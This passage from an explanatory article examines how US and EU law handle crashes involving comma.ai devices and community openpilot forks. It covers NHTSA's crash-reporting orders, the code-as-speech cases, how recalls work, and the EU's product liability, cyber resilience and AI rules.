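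The agency has since applied this view to driver assistance. NHTSA's crash-reporting order, *Standing General Order 2021-01* (2021), defines equipment to include any software "used to control or operate a motor vehicle". A manufacturer is anyone who develops such equipment, including an individual. Neither definition depends on price, so the volunteer who wrote the fork would be a manufacturer. However, only the companies on an attached list have to report. Comma.ai was on it, with Hotz named as chief executive.

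NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) still lists comma.ai. The company must report a crash within five days of learning of it if a Level 2 system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the impact and the crash killed someone, sent someone to hospital, set off an air bag or involved hitting a cyclist or pedestrian. The duty covers any car with Level 2 driver assistance that includes comma.ai's equipment, so it still applies after the owner installs a fork. Comma.ai would have to report the Civic's crash even if it learned of the crash only from a newspaper. The maximum penalty is $27,874 a day.

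Neither the fork's author nor the driver would have a duty to report a crash. NHTSA acknowledges on its page *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* that the maker of a Level 2 system may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch. A driver who was looking at her phone when she crashed has little reason to contact the maker.

These orders show how NHTSA understands its powers, a view that a court may not share. The Safety Act defines a manufacturer as someone who manufactures or assembles equipment, or imports it for resale, and NHTSA itself added "developing". Since the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright*, judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear law. No court appears to have decided whether NHTSA can regulate someone who only publishes driving code for free.

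Comma.ai would gain little now from winning Hotz's argument. It sells devices, which are motor vehicle equipment on almost any reading, and the current investigation covers them as well as openpilot. If he was right, the argument now mostly protects developers who write forks.

Comma.ai also cannot end an investigation by blaming drivers. NHTSA stated in 2021 that foreseeable misuse, including overreliance on a system, can amount to a safety defect, citing a 1975 ruling about pickup trucks. So the woman in the Civic can be fully responsible for her driving while comma.ai is still responsible for a device that made her inattention likely.

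### What the courts said about code as speech

The second half of Hotz's argument draws on two cases about encryption. In the 1990s the US government treated posting an encryption program online as exporting it, and required a licence. Daniel Bernstein, a graduate student at Berkeley, sued because he wanted to publish a program he had written. In 1999 a federal appeals court ruled in his favour. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to one another, and that making them get permission before publishing it violated the constitutional right to free speech. But the court withdrew this ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before they did.

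Peter Junger, a law professor, wanted to post encryption programs on his website. In his case, *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a different appeals court agreed that the Constitution protects source code. It added that judges should also consider what the code does when deciding whether the government may regulate it. The court sent the case back without deciding whether the new export rules were valid.

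These rulings make it hard for a government to require volunteers to get a licence before posting a fork. They leave open how much protection code has when it can steer a car. Neither case was about a right to run the code or whether people it injures can claim compensation. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court accepted that code is speech but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did.

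Kit Walsh, a lawyer at the Electronic Frontier Foundation, told IEEE Spectrum that publishing code is like publishing instructions, which the government generally can't punish even if they are dangerous to follow. She found the argument that code can be regulated for what it does especially weak for openpilot, because users had to combine it with hardware themselves. This was a good point in 2016, when users needed a soldering iron, but it is weaker now that drivers buy a finished device and type in a web address to install the software.

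Walsh also said it might be unlawful to drive an unsafe car or to sell defective hardware for modifying one. A state could therefore ban uninspected forks from public roads, or set standards for devices that run them, without stopping anyone from publishing code.

### How a recall works

A recall begins when a maker decides its product has a safety defect, or when NHTSA orders a recall after an investigation. A maker that identifies a defect has five working days to report it. It must then notify owners, normally within 60 days, and repair or replace the equipment free of charge. For equipment such as the comma four, the Safety Act requires the maker to send a letter to the most recent purchaser it knows of.

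Comma.ai has its customers' addresses, so the letter would probably reach the woman in the Civic. The fork's author, who has no customers, could correct the public copy and post a notice, but wouldn't know who had downloaded the old version or copied it into another fork. The author probably couldn't afford to send 5,000 letters either.

Even companies with customer records struggle to find every affected product. In 2025, several truck and bus makers recalled vehicles because battery packs from the same supplier, BorgWarner, had loose hardware inside. According to NHTSA, Volvo Trucks counted 13 affected vehicles in February and 174 by July. BorgWarner filed its own recall at the end of May, almost four months after Volvo's. A fault in comma.ai's driving model could spread similarly through forks, but nobody would have a list of the cars.

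Updating every car doesn't guarantee that the fault is fixed. Waymo recalled the software of its driverless taxis because the cars might pass stopped school buses. It had updated every affected car by 17 November 2025, over three weeks before it filed the recall. But most of the incidents that NHTSA identified in its investigation happened after the update, and on 6 November 2026 the agency began examining whether the remedy had worked.

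### The European rules

If the crash happened in Spain, the driver's insurer would probably pay the cyclist first. EU law sets the minimum cover for injuries at €1.3 million per person or €6.45 million per accident, far more than California's minimum. The insurer or the cyclist could then consider a claim against the companies.

The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It counts software as a product, which settles the question that divided the American lawyers. A manufacturer is strictly liable for injuries caused by a defect and can't exclude that liability by contract. If the cyclist has a plausible claim but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused his injury. This could help him a great deal if the software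 is a neural network.

The directive doesn't apply to free and open-source software that someone develops or supplies outside a commercial activity. The fork's author is therefore exempt if they charge nothing and earn nothing from it, although the cyclist could still sue them for carelessness under national law. A shop that installed the fork on devices and sold them would not be exempt.

Comma.ai is not exempt from the directive for the devices it sells or the openpilot software on them. The directive might also cover its free code on its own. According to the directive's introduction, software is commercial if users provide personal data in exchange for it, unless the developer uses the data only to improve security, compatibility or interoperability. Comma.ai trains its driving models on data that openpilot uploads.

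Comma.ai's liability for the fork would depend largely on whether it had consented to the change. According to the directive's introduction, a manufacturer doesn't consent merely by making it technically possible to connect other software, so the setup screen alone would probably not make comma.ai liable for the fork. If the defect were in comma.ai's own device, however, the driver's inattention wouldn't reduce what the company owed the cyclist.

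Two other EU laws set duties in advance instead of compensating people afterwards. The Cyber Resilience Act covers security flaws, and most of it applies from 11 December 2027. It defines **open-source software stewards** as organisations that give lasting support to free software intended for commercial use. A typical steward is a foundation that maintains a program like OpenSSL; an individual volunteer doesn't qualify. Stewards must have a documented security policy, cooperate with the authorities and, to the extent that they are involved in development, report flaws that attackers are exploiting, but they can't be fined.

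This law would do little for the cyclist, because a model detecting him too late isn't a security flaw. It also excludes products covered by the EU's safety rules for vehicles or medical devices. It is less clear whether this exclusion applies to a steering device that nobody submitted for vehicle approval.

The AI Act exempts AI systems released under free and open-source licences unless they are high-risk, banned or subject to its transparency rules, as chatbots are. Its separate rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. Developers who publish such a model's weights and details of its design under a free licence don't have to prepare the technical documentation required of others, but they must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. They lose the exemption if the model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took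 more than 10²⁵ calculations.

None of this directly determines how well a car must detect cyclists. Software that serves as a safety component in a car could count as high-risk under the AI Act, but the Act leaves the requirements to the EU's vehicle rules. The Commission must take the Act's standards for high-risk AI into account when it writes those rules.
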